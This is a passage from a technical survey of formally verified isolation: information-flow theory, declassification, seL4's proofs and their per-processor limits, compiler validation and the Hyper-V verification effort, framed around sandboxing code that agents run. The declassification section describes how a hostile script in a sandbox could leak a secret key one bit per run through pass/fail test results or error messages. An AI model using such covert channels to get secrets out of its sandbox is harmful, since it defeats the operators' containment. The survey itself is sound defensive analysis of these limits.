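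Specifications often leave choices open, such as which free page of memory to allocate, and an implementation can leak information through how it makes those choices. In Morgan's example, a program chooses a visible variable *v* from a set *T* of possible values. An observer who sees *v* learns nothing about a hidden variable *h*, because any value in *T* could have appeared whatever *h* was. But "set *v* to *h*" is a valid refinement, since it always picks an allowed value, and it reveals *h* completely. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, call this the refinement paradox. In a kernel, the specification might allow any free page, and the code might pick one based on what another program had just done.

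The name may be undeserved. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* cites the computer scientist Bill Roscoe's objection that a process allowed to behave insecurely was never secure. Murray and colleagues build this view into their definition. If an action can have several outcomes from the same state, the unwinding conditions must hold for every pair of them, so all the outcomes must look the same to every domain. A specification containing "choose *v* from *T*" therefore fails, and refinement preserves the property for any specification that passes. The drawback is that the specification has to spell out how the kernel makes any choice that a program could observe.

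### Declassification

Suppose an agent's script processes confidential customer records inside a sandbox, and the operator wants only the pass or fail result of the tests to reach the model outside. The script is now on the private side, and the observer is anyone who can read the model's prompt. Strict noninterference would forbid releasing even the test result, because that result depends on the records. Releasing it requires declassification, a deliberate exception to noninterference.

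In a survey of the theory, Sabelfeld and Sands classify such exceptions by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. In this example, the system releases a single value, pass or fail. A small reporter program written by the operator controls the release, and the script doesn't. The value leaves on the one connection from the reporter to the harness, once per test run, after the run has finished.

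An intransitive policy from sandbox to reporter to outside handles part of this by forcing every flow through the reporter and hiding anything the script does after the last report. It does not restrict what the reporter sends, so a reporter that forwarded all the customer records would satisfy the policy. Rushby makes the same reservation about the encryption device, treating what the cipher and the bypass must do as a separate problem.

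To limit what leaves, let `result(s)` be the test result in state *s* and weaken step consistency for the reporting action:

```
if s ~outside t and result(s) = result(t),
then step(s, report) ~outside step(t, report)
```

A reporter that sends only the result meets this condition, but one that forwards a customer's name doesn't, because two states can have the same result and different names.

Nelson and colleagues found three ways of handling declassification in verified systems. One is an intransitive policy. Another, used for the Ironclad applications, is to prove noninterference for everything except the component that releases information, and to prove separately that this component meets a functional specification. The third is to keep a strict policy and write exceptions for particular operations. The SFSCQ file system, for example, needs an exception for changing a file's owner,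 because if Alice gives Bob a file, two states that differ only in its contents look the same to Bob before the transfer and different afterwards. Each exception is another assumption that someone has to read before relying on the theorem. The Nitro proof similarly establishes confidentiality only "up to permitted declassification flows".

None of these methods controls what a hostile script puts into the released value. Suppose the sandbox also contains a secret key. The script can make a test fail whenever the first bit of the key is 1, so two runs with different first bits produce different results. The condition above compares only states whose results are equal, so this leak doesn't violate it. The script can leak the second bit on the next run, and so on. Leaking a 256-bit key this way takes 256 runs, or less than nine minutes at 30 runs a minute. If the result includes the text of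 error messages, the script can leak the whole key in one run.

Van der Meyden gives a similar example, in which a trusted component forwards an email attachment without opening it. TA-security allows this because the component was permitted to have the attachment's contents. His stricter definition, TO-security, lets a component pass on only what it has observed. It would stop the attachment but not the encoded key, because the reporter observes whether the tests passed.

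The condition does limit the rate of the leak. If the reporter sends exactly one pass or fail per run, *n* runs reveal at most *n* bits of the key, so an operator can cap the leak by limiting the number of runs. This bound counts only the outputs in the model. If the script can also control how long a run takes, the delay can leak more bits, and the proof doesn't cover them unless the model includes run time among the things the observer can see.

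## seL4: what is proved about the kernel and on which processors

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only address spaces, threads, communication and scheduling in privileged mode. File systems, network code and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary user programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW), finished proving its C code functionally correct in July 2009. Later proofs show that it enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality, though only on some processors.

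### Capabilities and memory

A program on seL4 can affect the rest of the machine only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a thread or a page of memory, that also carries the right to use it. The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in tables that the program can't write to, and the program refers to them by slot number, much as a Linux program refers to an open file by a small integer. A call to send a message using slot 7 fails if that slot is empty or if its capability doesn't allow sending. Guessing other numbers doesn't help a script, because its table holds only the capabilities it was given.

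Most other systems check a requester's identity against a list of permissions. Heiser points out that this exposes them to confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. On seL4, a program has to name the capability that each request relies on.

Suppose a page of physical memory holds a private key, and a script has no capability to that page. The script's page tables have no entry for the page, and the script can't write one, because page tables are kernel objects and never appear in a program's memory. It can make a system call to add an entry, but the call requires a capability to the page. Another program could pass it that capability, but only over a channel for which the script also holds a capability. What the script could ever reach therefore depends on which programs hold which capabilities at the start,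 and an operator can work this out before the script runs.

This argument fails if the same memory can be a page table and an ordinary page at once. seL4's memory allocation prevents this. At start-up, the kernel sets aside space for its own global data and a small stack, and gives the first user program capabilities to all the rest, known as untyped memory. A program with an untyped capability can ask the kernel to retype some of that memory into objects, including page tables, capability tables, thread control blocks (the kernel's records of threads) and frames (the pages that programs use for their own data). The kernel checks that each new object lies wholly inside the untyped region and doesn't overlap an existing one.

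Every new object uses memory that some program supplied, so the kernel has no memory pool of its own to exhaust. A script that creates threads until creation fails uses up only its own allotment. The failure reveals nothing about other programs' memory, so seL4 avoids the leak that Nelson and colleagues describe in a kernel with one shared pool.

A program can use a capability it holds to derive a new one with the same or fewer rights, which it can pass on and later revoke. The kernel records in a tree which capability came from which, so revoking one also removes everything derived from it. A supervisor that keeps the untyped capability for a script's memory can therefore reclaim all of that memory without the script's cooperation. Destroying a large object can take a long time, so the kernel pauses at fixed points to check for interrupts. It stores its progress in the last remaining capability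 to the object, called a zombie capability, and resumes from there.

### The refinement proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call without saying how the kernel achieves it. The design specification, which a tool generates from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The most detailed level is the C code itself, translated into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The levels differ, for example, in how they choose the next thread to run:

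| Level | Choice of the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Design specification | Searches queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that is ready |
| C code | Does the same search with arrays, pointers and packed bit fields |

Each level refines the one above it. To prove this, let *a* be a state of the more abstract level and *c* a state of the more detailed one, and let *R*(*a*, *c*) mean that they correspond. The proof has to show the following for every step:

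```
if R(a, c) and c can step to c',
then a can step to some a' for which R(a', c')
```

Suppose threads A and B are both ready and A has the higher priority. The design's scheduler picks A. The abstract specification allows A, B or the idle thread, so it also allows this step, and the states still correspond afterwards. If every step can be matched in this way, the states correspond after any number of steps, by induction. Klein and colleagues proved this correspondence between the abstract specification and the design, and between the design and the C code. Together, the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

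In the model, a step taken by a user program can change anything the program is allowed to access, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

The design's steps would stop matching those of the abstract specification if the kernel's data became corrupted. For example, if a queue still held a pointer to a deleted thread, the design would treat whatever now occupied that memory as a thread, and no step of the abstract specification would match. The proof therefore relies on more than 150 invariants about the kernel's data. Some require that objects don't overlap and that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type. Others keep linked lists well formed. The most difficult invariants are about seL4's own algorithms. One of the simpler examples of these is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting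 for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, and proving this took about 80% of the effort in the proof linking the abstract specification to the design.

Many of the invariants exist because memory can change its use. Before the kernel lets a script write to memory that used to hold a thread control block, it must know that nothing still refers to the old thread. Otherwise, the script could forge a thread for the kernel to use. Searching the whole machine for references would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether the memory's untyped capability has any children in the tree, which takes a simple pointer comparison. In simplified form, the proof that this check is enough uses these invariants:

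- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Every capability to an object inside an untyped region descends from the region's untyped capability.
- If object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*.

The kernel can safely reuse a region of memory if the region's untyped capability has no children. In that case, no capabilities to objects in the region exist. These objects contain no references, because every object with references has a capability to it. Any object that is referred to contains a reference back, so nothing refers to these objects either.

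The refinement proof also implies that the kernel never dereferences a null pointer or overruns a buffer, and that it returns from every system call whatever arguments a script passes. No C function can be left out of the proof by accident, according to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum. The proof takes in the complete source file for a configuration and fails if any function the kernel calls has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption.

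The first proof took 11 person-years, plus about 9 more for tools and libraries, and came to 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to Intel processors had found 16 defects in the code. The proof found another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. For example, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with null, although the controller signals "no interrupt" with 0xFF.

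Heiser reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. When developers change the kernel, they have to update the proofs, and the work this takes depends on how many invariants the change affects. Klein and colleagues added a system call that combines several existing ones and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Adding single-use reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. This is one reason features can stay unverified for years after they appear in the kernel.

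### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Functional correctness guarantees only that the code follows its specification, and a specification could let one program overwrite another's memory. Further theorems rule this out for the specification and, through refinement, for the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states these theorems and their conditions.

Under the integrity theorem, an application can't modify data without authorisation. Capabilities determine what is authorised, so components meant to be isolated must have no write access to each other.

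The availability theorem states that an application can't interfere with other applications' access to resources. For memory, this depends on the kernel never allocating any on its own initiative. Processor time is harder to protect. The standard scheduler runs the highest-priority thread that is ready, so a high-priority script in an endless loop can starve the lower-priority threads it competes with.

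The confidentiality theorem, a form of nonleakage, states that an application can't learn information from others without authorisation. It holds only between scheduler domains. A domain is a group of threads, and the kernel runs the domains in turn, each for a fixed time. Within a domain, threads compete by priority, so a low-priority script can tell when a higher-priority thread is busy. If two customers' scripts share a domain, the confidentiality theorem doesn't limit what they can learn about each other, though the integrity theorem can still protect each customer's data from changes by the other's script.

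Giving each customer a separate domain causes long waits because the turns are fixed. With 100 domains and 1 millisecond for each, a script waits 99 milliseconds for its next turn even if every other domain is idle. Until 2026, developers also had to compile a single schedule into the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, added a verified way to load schedules while the system is running. A system can now use long turns while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards. The theorem covers only the channels in its hardware model, which omits timing channels.

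### Setting up the capabilities

The security theorems hold only if capabilities are distributed correctly when the system starts. Developers can specify the intended distribution in capDL, a language for listing the objects in a system and the capabilities each program holds. For a sandboxed script, the description might list one thread, an address space with its frames and a single channel to the harness. At boot, a user-level program called the system initialiser reads the description, creates the objects and distributes the capabilities. A proof shows that the resulting system matches the description. The operator still has to check that the description grants only the capabilities each program should have.

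capDL describes a fixed arrangement, which suits a car or a drone better than a service that creates sandboxes on demand. Such a service needs another program to hand out capabilities after boot, and the initialiser's proof doesn't cover that program.

### Proofs for each processor

The theorems proved about seL4 vary by processor. The table starts from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and adds later results. In May 2026, that list still showed as unfinished two proofs that Proofcraft has since announced: the security proofs for AArch64, Arm's 64-bit architecture, and the C-level proof for the mixed-criticality (MCS) kernel on RISC-V. The machine-code column shows whether a further proof covers the compiler's output.

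| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | System initialiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 (32-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARMv7 with floating point | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ARMv7, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AArch64, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No | Started |
| RISC-V (64-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
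| RISC-V (64-bit), MCS | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| x86-64 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the RISC-V proofs of integrity, confidentiality and machine code to 2021. On RISC-V and x86-64, the functional correctness proof doesn't yet cover the fast path, an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages. The proofs don't cover the IOMMU in any configuration.

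The AArch64 result matters most for running agents, because it is the only configuration with both hypervisor mode and the security proofs. Virtual machines made those proofs harder. Barry (2026), who worked on them at Proofcraft, explains that the kernel loads the state of a virtual processor, and of the floating-point unit, into physical registers, where it can remain after the kernel switches to another thread. If the next thread could read those registers, it would learn the previous thread's data without accessing that thread's memory, so the proof has to cover what stays in the registers as well as what is in memory. The AArch64 result applies to more than one board. The seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) that every Arm platform seL4 supports now has a verified configuration.

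x86-64, the architecture of Intel and AMD servers, has functional correctness only. Its verified configuration also leaves out hypervisor mode, so an operator who runs virtual machines on seL4 on an Intel server relies on kernel code that nobody has verified.

### Multicore and mixed-criticality kernels

All of these proofs cover a kernel running on a single core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) qualifies the description of seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel with the footnote "only when running on a single core". The proofs treat the kernel's work as a sequence of steps without outside interference. Even interrupts have to wait until the kernel checks for them. Kernel code often breaks an invariant for a few instructions, for example while it adds a thread to a queue, and restores it before anything else can run. A second core could read the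 queue before the invariant is restored.

seL4 has a multicore configuration in which the cores share one kernel, but it is unverified. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a different design, the multikernel, which runs a separate instance of seL4 on each core. Each instance still executes sequentially, so much of the existing proof should carry over. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this work to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, an operator with a 64-core server can have the proofs for only one of its cores.

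The MCS (mixed-criticality systems) kernel adds limits on processor time, which would stop a script's endless loop from taking the time other programs need. Mixed-criticality systems, such as those in cars, run safety-critical tasks on the same processor as less important ones. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can run at high priority without taking more than 20% of the processor.

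In March 2026, Heiser expected verification of this kernel to finish in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now porting it to AArch64. An operator who wants time limits on AArch64 today therefore cannot use the configuration that has the security proofs.

### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, no functional correctness defect has turned up in verified code. It also reports no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. The Foundation has an interest in this record, since its founding members include UNSW, where seL4's creators work. But the code is public, and at the 2021 DEF CON security conference, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to "steal" a drone that ran seL4. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system.

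The record counts only departures from the specification, not all unwanted behaviour. The release notes for seL4 14.0.0 describe a bug on Arm that could undo a virtual machine monitor's changes to a virtual processor's timer registers. One of the people who found it was working on the AArch64 integrity proof, after the functional correctness proof for AArch64 was complete. So either the specification allowed this behaviour, or it came from code that the earlier proof assumed was correct.

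Unverified configurations have had more serious defects. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer error that let a user program crash the multicore hypervisor configuration on Arm. Version 14.0.0 fixed a mistake in the records for virtual processors on Intel chips, which could also crash the whole system and had been present since version 4.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw on Intel chips that let a malicious guest, working with a malicious virtual machine monitor, escape and run its own code in kernel mode.

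That release also fixed a critical defect that affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode off, a program could map a page, remove the page table that contained it, and then ask the kernel to do cache maintenance on the page. The kernel didn't check that the page was still mapped, so the kernel faulted and crashed the machine. The proof hadn't caught this because it assumes the cache operations behave correctly. Systems built with seL4's standard frameworks don't give their components the capabilities needed for the attack, but a script that held untyped memory could have created those capabilities.

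Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, followed an audit of unverified configurations and of code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Anthropic reported some of the issues fixed in the release. The Foundation recommends that all users upgrade, including those running verified configurations.

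## From source code to machine code

seL4's functional correctness proof covers its C code, but the processor executes instructions that a compiler, usually GCC, produces from that code. The proof applies to those instructions only if the compiler makes no mistakes and gives the C code the same meaning as the proof does. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a testing project that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. More recently, GCC 14.2 miscompiled the call that a program on RISC-V uses to give up its turn on the processor, a problem the seL4 Foundation fixed in July 2026.

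Only the compiler that builds the isolation layer matters for isolation. If another compiler mistranslates the model-generated code, the result is still an untrusted program, which the layer has to confine anyway. WebAssembly is an exception because the compiler that translates it to machine code enforces the isolation.

### Two meanings for the same C code

A compiler without bugs can still depart from the proof, because the C standard leaves some choices open. One of them is how many bytes an enumeration occupies:

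```c
enum kind { FREE, PAGE, TABLE };

struct slot {
    enum kind kind;
    uint32_t owner;
};

void release(struct slot *s) {
    s->kind = FREE;
    s->owner = 0;
}
```

The C parser, the tool that translates seL4's code into Isabelle/HOL, assumed four bytes. GCC on Arm used the smallest type that fits, which here is one byte. Either way, `owner` starts at byte 4 and the whole structure takes up eight bytes:

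| Bytes | Proof's model | GCC on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `kind` | `kind` |
| 1–3 | `kind` | Unused padding |
| 4–7 | `owner` | `owner` |

In the proof's model, `release` sets all eight bytes to zero. The code GCC generates may set only five and leave bytes 1 to 3 unchanged. If the kernel later copies the whole structure to a script, the script may receive three bytes of somebody else's data instead of zeros. A test that reads back `kind` and `owner` would still pass, because it doesn't read those three bytes.

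Sewell and colleagues found this enumeration mismatch in seL4, though it had caused no serious harm. They removed it by declaring the affected types as `uint32_t`, which uses slightly more memory.

### Checking one compilation at a time

GCC is far too large to verify, so translation validation checks a single compilation instead. It tries to prove that the binary GCC produced refines the C code it was compiled from. GCC bugs that seL4 doesn't trigger are then irrelevant. It also doesn't matter whether GCC and the proof follow the C standard, provided both interpret seL4's code the same way. According to NICTA's *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013), the aim was to validate the proof's model of C more than to check compilers.

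The work on the binary takes place in HOL4, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle/HOL. Researchers at Cambridge had written a formal model of the Arm instruction set in HOL4 and tested it extensively against real chips. A decompiler uses the model to turn machine code into mathematical functions. In one of Sewell and colleagues' examples, GCC compiles a function that averages two unsigned integers into three instructions, which add two registers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. The decompiler produces

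```
avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1
```

and a theorem that running those three instructions leaves this value in register 0.

A second tool starts from the same Isabelle/HOL model of the C code that the functional correctness proof uses. It turns each function into a graph whose nodes assign a value, choose a branch or call another function. Pointers become plain 32-bit numbers, and structure fields become offsets. A special node, `Err`, stands for anything C forbids, such as using a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer. Compilers assume that programs never do these things when they optimise, and the earlier proof established that seL4 doesn't. The decompiled functions are translated into the same graph language, so the two versions of the kernel can be compared directly.

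The comparison pairs each C function with its counterpart in the binary. The tool assumes that both start with the same memory and arguments and that the C version never reaches `Err`, and it must show that they return the same result and leave the same memory. It uses an SMT solver to search for a starting state in which they differ. If none exists, the binary function refines the C one. For `release`, any starting memory in which byte 1 isn't already zero would be a counterexample. When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the called pair matches and returns equal results for equal arguments, so it can check each pair separately.

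Loops need more work, because a solver's formula describes a fixed number of steps. If a loop runs at most four times, the tool proves that a fifth pass is impossible and writes out the four passes in full. Otherwise it uses induction. Take the `copy` function from the first section, which counts *i* up to *n*. GCC might drop *i* and advance two pointers, *p* through the destination and *q* through the source, stopping when *q* reaches `src + n`. The tool has to find a relation between the two loops:

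```
p = dst + i,  q = src + i,  and the two memories are equal
```

This holds on the first visit, when *i* is 0. If it holds on one visit, both versions copy the same byte and move on by one, so it holds on the next. Both loops also stop together, because *q* equals `src + n` exactly when *i* equals *n*.

The tool finds such relations by trial and error, and a checker then has to prove them. A bad guess therefore wastes time but can't make a wrong binary pass. In 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, the first candidate to pass a quick test was correct, while the worst loop took 84 attempts.

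### Coverage at each optimisation level

Sewell and colleagues ran the tools on seL4 as compiled by GCC 4.5.1 at two optimisation levels:

| | `-O1` | `-O2` |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

The `-O1` proof covers every function that the C proof covered. Of the 26 functions it leaves out, 21 access the hardware directly, three are start-up functions with nested loops, and two belong to the fast path.

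At `-O2`, seL4's usual setting, GCC copied hardware operations into 47 more functions, so the tool could not check them. Most of the 18 failures came from loops that GCC had unrolled or rearranged so heavily that the tool could not find a point at which to match the source and the binary. An operator who wanted the proved binary had to use `-O1`, which made system calls 15–20% slower.

The check found no bugs in GCC, but it did find other mismatches between the compiler and the proof's model. For example, C lets a compiler assume that a program doesn't use the same memory as two incompatible types, but seL4 does this whenever it retypes memory. Sewell and colleagues argue that this is harmless because no system call both uses an object and retypes it. The C proof also had no adequate way to show that the kernel never overwrites its own code or stack, so they strengthened its checks to show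 this.

### Which processors have a verified binary

seL4's own documentation disagrees about this. The seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations gives binary correctness for one 32-bit Armv7 board and doesn't mention it under RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, from the UNSW group that did the work, describes toolchains for Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

seL4 has been verified to binary code on RISC-V. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a May 2021 post on Heiser's microkerneldude blog, announced the proof as the first for a 64-bit architecture. Moving from 32 bits was difficult because the number of states the solver has to consider grows exponentially with word size.

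But such a result applies to only one binary, and the tools have fallen behind both seL4 and GCC. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, writes that restoring the toolchain requires updating it for changes in both. Andronick, in *seL4 Foundation*, had already announced a release planned "without Binary Verification". The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that one page records what researchers have proved and the other what the project currently maintains. Similarly, a "Yes" for machine code in the earlier table of seL4 configurations means that somebody has verified a binary for that processor, not that the latest seL4 release, built with a current GCC, has such a proof. The Armv7 listing may be out of date in the same way.

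Spinale is rewriting the tool with money from the seL4 Foundation. By September 2025, the checker was complete, but the search for loop relations was unfinished, and support for AArch64 and `-O2` was still a goal. The work was continuing in 2026, according to that year's seL4 Summit abstracts, although the Foundation's verification roadmap from that spring doesn't include it.

AArch64 is the seL4 configuration that matters most for agents. In the comments on his 2021 post, Heiser said that translation validation for it "wouldn't be too bad" but would be of little use without a functional correctness proof. AArch64 now has that proof but still lacks translation validation, so anyone running agents on this version of seL4 has to trust GCC to compile the kernel correctly.

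### What the binary proof still trusts

Sewell and colleagues removed the compiler, the linker and the C parser from the trusted computing base. They added to it the model of the instruction set, the comparison tool, and a small, unproved conversion from decompiled functions to graphs. They also assume that the boot process loads the binary into memory correctly.

Neither proof covers the kernel's handwritten assembly, which was about 600 lines in 2013, or the code that manages caches and address translation. In hypervisor mode on Arm, for example, a recent seL4 defect could let one guest kernel overwrite another's value in the `PAR_EL1` register. Even a perfect check of GCC's output would have missed this defect. The seL4 Foundation notes that it affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching between threads works correctly.

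The SMT solvers are in the TCB as well. The tool runs the solver Z3 on each problem for two seconds and, if Z3 finds no answer, runs a second solver, SONOLAR, which handles large arrays better. The tool doesn't use SONOLAR to check Z3's answers, so if either solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the tool accepts a faulty function. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C* describes work on repeating the comparison inside Isabelle/HOL, so that a solver bug could make the proof fail but couldn't make a false result pass. That work was unfinished, and the seL4 project's page on proof assumptions still lists both solvers among the tools the project relies on.

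### Verified compilers

A compiler can also come with a proof that covers every program it compiles, which removes the need to check each binary. CompCert is a C compiler with such a proof, written in Rocq. The compiler-testing project tested it for about six CPU-years and found no wrong code generated by the verified part, but found five defects in the unverified front end, which reads the source text. CompCert has since gained a verified parser. The final binary still depends on an ordinary assembler and linker, which CompCert's theorem doesn't cover.

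Sewell and colleagues compiled seL4 with CompCert but were not satisfied with the result. CompCert's theorem uses its own model of C, in Rocq, while the seL4 proof uses another in Isabelle/HOL. Without a proof that the two models agree, a mismatch like the one in `release` could go unnoticed. That proof would have to be specific to seL4 because of how the seL4 model represents programs, so CompCert loses much of its advantage over checking the binary. Heiser adds that CompCert optimises kernel code much less well than GCC. A project can avoid the mismatch by using CompCert's model of C from the start, as the CertiKOS kernel does.

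CakeML's proof, in HOL4, goes further, covering compilation from source text to machine code, including the parser and the assembler. But CakeML is a functional language with automatic memory management. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes it as suitable for applications, but it does not suit a kernel that has to control every byte of memory. The same group is developing Pancake, a simpler language for lower-level code that reuses part of CakeML's compiler. By 2026, the group's engineers were using Pancake to rewrite C components of operating systems, including device drivers. The handwritten code that connects these programs to the hardware remains trusted.

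### Proofs about machine code

The remaining option is to state the property about the machine instructions and ignore the source code. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm and the Swedish institute SICS did this for PROSPER, a small hypervisor for 32-bit Arm processors. They proved isolation in HOL4, assuming that each handler, a routine that runs after a trap, satisfies a contract. A contract is a precondition and postcondition on registers and memory. For `release`, the precondition would be that register 0 holds the address of a slot, and the postcondition would be that the eight bytes there are zero and all other memory is unchanged. GCC's code would fail this contract under any interpretation of the C code.

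To check the contracts, the PROSPER team translated the instructions into a simpler intermediate language and passed the resulting formulas to an SMT solver. *Sound transpilation from binary to machine-independent code* (Metere, Lindner and Guanciale, 2018) points out that this method requires trusting the translation. The paper's translator produces a HOL4 proof with each translation, so only the solver still has to be trusted.

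Islaris, published in 2022, bases its model of the instruction set on the full specifications that Arm and RISC-V International maintain. These are much more complete than most models written for a proof, but too large to reason about directly. A tool therefore first uses an SMT solver to work out what each instruction does in the context where it runs, which cuts its description to a few lines. The user then proves the program correct in Rocq from these short descriptions. The examples are all short, and include exception-handling code from pKVM, Android's hypervisor.

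Every approach trusts a proof assistant and a model of the processor. They differ in what else they trust:

| Approach | Compiler | Linker | Handwritten assembly | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation validation (seL4) | Output checked | Output checked | Trusted | Trusted |
| CompCert | Proved, except parts of the front end | Trusted | Trusted | Not used |
| CakeML | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Not used |
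| PROSPER | Output checked | Output checked | Checked where a contract covers it | Trusted |
| Islaris | Output checked | Output checked | Checked | Trusted |

Of the approaches in this section, only proofs about machine code allow assembly to be verified in the same way as any other code, which suits a hypervisor's entry and exit routines. These proofs are hard to maintain, because a new compiler version can move values to different registers and break a proof even though the source hasn't changed. Sewell argues in a 2017 thesis that translation validation handles such changes better, because the tool works without information about which optimisations the compiler used.

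### Kernels written in Rust

The gap between proof and binary remains for Rust, the language of Firecracker and of the verified component in AWS's Nitro hypervisor. Verification tools for Rust generally work on the source code or on an intermediate form inside the compiler. The rest of the compiler, including the large optimiser LLVM, produces the binary without a correctness proof. Rust also lets the compiler reorder the fields of an ordinary structure, so a proof that assumes a particular layout can go wrong, much as happened with `release`.

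Translation validation could close this gap in principle. The tool would need each Rust function's meaning, as defined in the proof, expressed in the same graph language as the decompiled binary. Choosing an optimisation level would be difficult. Rust code typically calls many small functions and relies on the compiler to inline them, so lowering optimisation to something like `-O1` would probably slow it down more than it slowed seL4. At higher levels, the compiler would produce the inlined functions and rearranged loops that the tool could not handle at `-O2`.

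A team could start by proving that the machine code of the functions that write page tables and save registers meets its contracts. Serval, a framework for automated proofs, already lets developers check the compiled instructions of small security monitors. The team would still have to trust the compiler for the rest of the hypervisor, where a miscompiled function could overwrite a page table.

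## Proofs of whole hypervisors: the Hyper-V effort and CertiKOS

seL4's proofs cover only a single core, but a server hypervisor runs on all cores at once, and two cores may update the same table. Two projects set out to verify a complete multiprocessor hypervisor. From 2007, Microsoft and its German research partners tried to prove the correctness of Hyper-V, a commercial product whose developers hadn't written it with verification in mind. Researchers at Yale wrote a much smaller kernel, CertiKOS, together with its proof.

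### Invariants in Hyper-V's own code

The Hyper-V work was part of Verisoft XT, a research project with German government funding. Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues built the VCC verifier for the task. Their paper *VCC* (2009) lists Hyper-V at 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, though Microsoft's VCC project page gives a total of about 60,000 lines. Engineers write annotations into the C source, and the preprocessor removes them before ordinary compilation. VCC checks each function separately, relying only on the contracts of the functions it calls, and passes the resulting formulas to the SMT solver Z3.

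Contracts work well for data that only one thread can change. For shared data, VCC adds invariants to the data structures themselves. Hyper-V keeps a record, called a partition, for each virtual machine. In Cohen and colleagues' simplified example, a shared word also holds one bit per partition, which is 1 when a signal is waiting for that machine. The annotated record looks roughly like this:

```
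struct partition {
    life_state state;
    unsigned idx;
    ghost bool signaled;
    invariant: signaled equals bit idx of the shared word
    invariant: if signaled, then state is ACTIVE
};
```

The field `signaled` is ghost state, which exists only in the proof and takes up no memory in the running hypervisor. It lets the partition's invariants refer to a bit stored elsewhere.

Another thread could break the second invariant by setting bit 3 while partition 3 is shutting down, without touching the partition's record. The shared word therefore has its own invariant, which compares the states before and after each write and requires that if bit *i* changes, partition *i*'s invariants must still hold. VCC also checks, from the type declarations alone, that a change that respects the invariants of the objects it modifies cannot break any other object's invariant. The proof of a function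 then only has to consider the objects the function changes, however many threads are running.

A thread sending a signal also needs a guarantee that the partition will stay active between its check and its write. It holds a claim, a ghost object that records a fact and rules out any change that would make it false. The function checks whether the partition is active and returns if it isn't. Otherwise, it sets the bit and updates `signaled` in one atomic step. At the start of every atomic step, VCC discards earlier facts about shared data, since other threads may have changed it, and keeps only what the invariants and claims guarantee.

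### How far the Hyper-V proof got

By June 2009, fourteen engineers had verified about 350 functions, or roughly 20% of the code. VCC's method had changed so much in late 2008 that they had to start the annotations over. They had since written about 13,500 lines of new annotations and were verifying two functions a day. If the remaining functions were of similar size, about 1,400 were left, which would have taken nearly three more years at that rate.

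Cohen and colleagues describe solver time as the main obstacle. The average function needed 25 seconds, but the slowest needed about 2,000, and one proof had taken 50,000 before improvements brought it below 1,000. They found that waits of more than a minute slowed the engineers down, and that functions needing an hour or more were essentially intractable. Engineers spent most of their time on failed proof attempts, which tended to take even longer than successful ones.

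Hyper-V's memory management was also hard to specify. It used shadow page tables, which combine the guest's address translation and the hypervisor's in a single table. Simple ways of maintaining these tables can slow some workloads by 50% or more, so Hyper-V used a complex algorithm with dozens of optimisations. Many of these depended on exactly how the processor caches address translations, so the team had to build the first accurate formal model of this caching on x86 processors.

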